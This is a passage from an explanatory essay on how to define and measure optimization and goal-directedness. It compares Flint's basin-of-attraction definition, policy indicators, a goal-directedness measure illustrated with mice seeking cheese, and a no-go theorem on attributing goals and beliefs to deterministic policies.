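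The definition excludes some other trivial cases. For example, the cap on a bottle keeps the water inside, but the water started inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, it has no tendency to go back.

Flint's definition counts the ball in the bowl as a weak optimizing system. A barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, which increases with the range of disturbances the system can overcome. Altair also accepts that simple systems like the ball are optimizers, but thinks agents are the more interesting kind.

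Some rolling balls hardly count as optimizers by Yudkowsky's standard, which is whether a goal helps an observer predict the outcome. His wiki entry *Optimization*, which shares its title with his 2008 essay and which he last edited in May 2026, gives the example of a ball on a rugged mountain. An observer can best predict where the ball will stop by following it downhill until it gets stuck in a pit. An observer who assumes that it will avoid the pits to reach the bottom will get the wrong answer. The ball would also get stuck in different pits from different starting points, so if the observer kept its first stopping place as the target, it would reach that target less reliably than the ball in the bowl would.

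Some readers of Flint's essay thought his definition was too narrow in another way. One objected that it requires a process that takes time, whereas a program can find the minimum of a function in a single step by solving an equation. Overwriting a number during that calculation would probably ruin the answer, but it would be strange to deny that the program optimizes. Convergence despite disturbance therefore seems better as evidence of optimization than as a requirement for it.

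### Why the policy indicator passes

Running a process again under new conditions does not rule out the policy indicator, which already covers every condition. If the cyclist follows "north on green, east on red", her rides vary from day to day with the lights, but they all match the policy. Against a baseline of coin-flip turns, every ride scores 3 bits, so she averages 3 bits with the same target throughout.

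The frictionless puck passes in the same way. The target "wherever a puck that starts here at this speed ends up" is the same in every run, and the puck always reaches it. If outcomes record both the starting cell and the final cell, the puck averages 10 bits, as much as the ball. A fair coin still fails, because no rule determines which string comes next. With policy indicators, repeated runs can therefore distinguish predictable processes from random ones, but not the ball from the puck.

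Flint's definition does separate them, because his targets are configurations. The cyclist's policy can take her to any of the four corners, depending on the lights, so it doesn't converge on a small set of configurations. An observer could avoid this result by counting a record of the lights and turns as part of the configuration.

The policy indicator also has to come from someone who knows the whole policy. Suppose an observer sees a single ride and then writes down a policy indicator for the cyclist. The ride settles three of the fourteen cases, and she guesses the other eleven at random. The chance that the next ride matches her indicator depends on when its lights first differ from those of the first ride:

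| Lights first differ at | Probability | Guesses that have to be right | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 1/2 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Second crossing | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Third crossing | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nowhere | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

Overall, her indicator has a 5/16 chance of fitting the second ride. If she corrects it each time it fails, she is changing the target again, but once she has seen all fourteen cases, it will fit every further ride and need no more corrections.

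### Limiting the goals that count

If repeated runs can't exclude the policy indicator, a measure needs some other restriction on goals. MacDermott and three co-authors build one into *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a given utility function, their measure works as follows:

1. For each average utility that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent every level of skill at pursuing the goal.
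2. Choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Calculate how much better its predictions are than uniform guesses, averaged over the system's behavior.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If it always moves toward the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts its move perfectly and the score is 1 bit. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure captures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance, good or bad, was an accident.

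Thirty fair coin flips score 0 under any fixed utility function, including the indicator for a string that has already come up, because nothing predicts a fair coin better than even odds. But the paper also lets an observer replace the average over the system's behavior with an average over recorded runs. If she has only one recorded run and chooses the utility function afterwards, the history indicator for that run scores 30 bits again, because a policy that always produces the recorded string predicts the record perfectly.

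When the goal is unknown, the measure uses whichever utility function gives the highest score. To prevent this from always finding a trivial goal, the observer chooses a set of *target variables* and considers only utility functions of those variables. She can leave out the system's own actions. The scores for four mice show how much depends on her choice:

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Direction it moves | Cheese's position and direction it moves |
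|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always moves left | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Moves at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last column, the utility function can depend on both variables, so it can be a policy indicator that rewards whatever the mouse does in each situation. Every deterministic mouse then gets the maximum score. The paper states that all deterministic policies have maximal goal-directedness toward their own actions, but the first row shows that this needs a qualification. If a system responds to what it observes, the target variables must include its observations as well as its actions.

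When actions are left out, an observer who doesn't think to include the variable that a system's goal depends on will get a misleadingly low score. The paper therefore treats the measure as evidence from a particular set of variables, and a lack of such evidence doesn't show that the system has no goal.

Searching for the best utility function can also narrow a goal to fit the behavior, even without the policy indicator. One experiment enlarged the goal region in a small grid world from one square to as many as four. Policies that were optimal for the larger regions scored lower under the real reward, because it was now easier to earn. Their scores stayed high under a utility function fitted to their behavior, because they headed for the nearest goal squares and the fitted function could reward only those. Although this goal was fitted after the fact, the policies still had to reach those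 squares reliably despite a random wind that pushed them off course.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) restricts goals by their form. It treats a system as trying to maximize the probability that a single event, called success, happens at least once. There are no degrees of success and no rewards to add up. But the observer may attribute any beliefs about the environment to the system, even beliefs that are nothing like its real surroundings.

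This restriction doesn't exclude the policy indicator. For any deterministic policy, the observer can, for example, attribute to the system the belief that success has a one-half chance of occurring at each step while it follows the policy, and no chance once it departs from it. Following the policy forever then makes success certain, but departing after three steps lowers its probability to 7/8. If the system also believes that every sequence of inputs is possible, every other policy has a lower probability of success.

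McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because an observer can't identify agents just by checking whether a system's behavior is optimal for some goal and beliefs.

An observer who checks the trivial attribution again later may have to update it but never has to replace it. A policy that is optimal for some goal and beliefs now will provably be optimal for an updated version of them after any possible sequence of actions and inputs. The update has to assume that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at the first step and entering environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters Y, where it needs action B to succeed. If it can't tell X from Y, it should choose B, even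 though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded.

The authors doubt that the trivial attribution would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework can't rank it below a better one. They suspect that the solution involves *bounded rationality*, which compares a system only with others that have similar limits on memory or other resources. Such limits can change which policies are best. In a simple version of a classic problem, an absent-minded driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first exit, and if he never exits, he misses both. Flipping a coin at each exit gives him a one-quarter chance of success, which is the best he can do.

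Comparing a policy with fewer alternatives doesn't by itself rule out the trivial attribution, because a policy that beats all others also beats the others in any smaller group it belongs to. To exclude the policy indicator, bounded rationality would also have to limit which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute.
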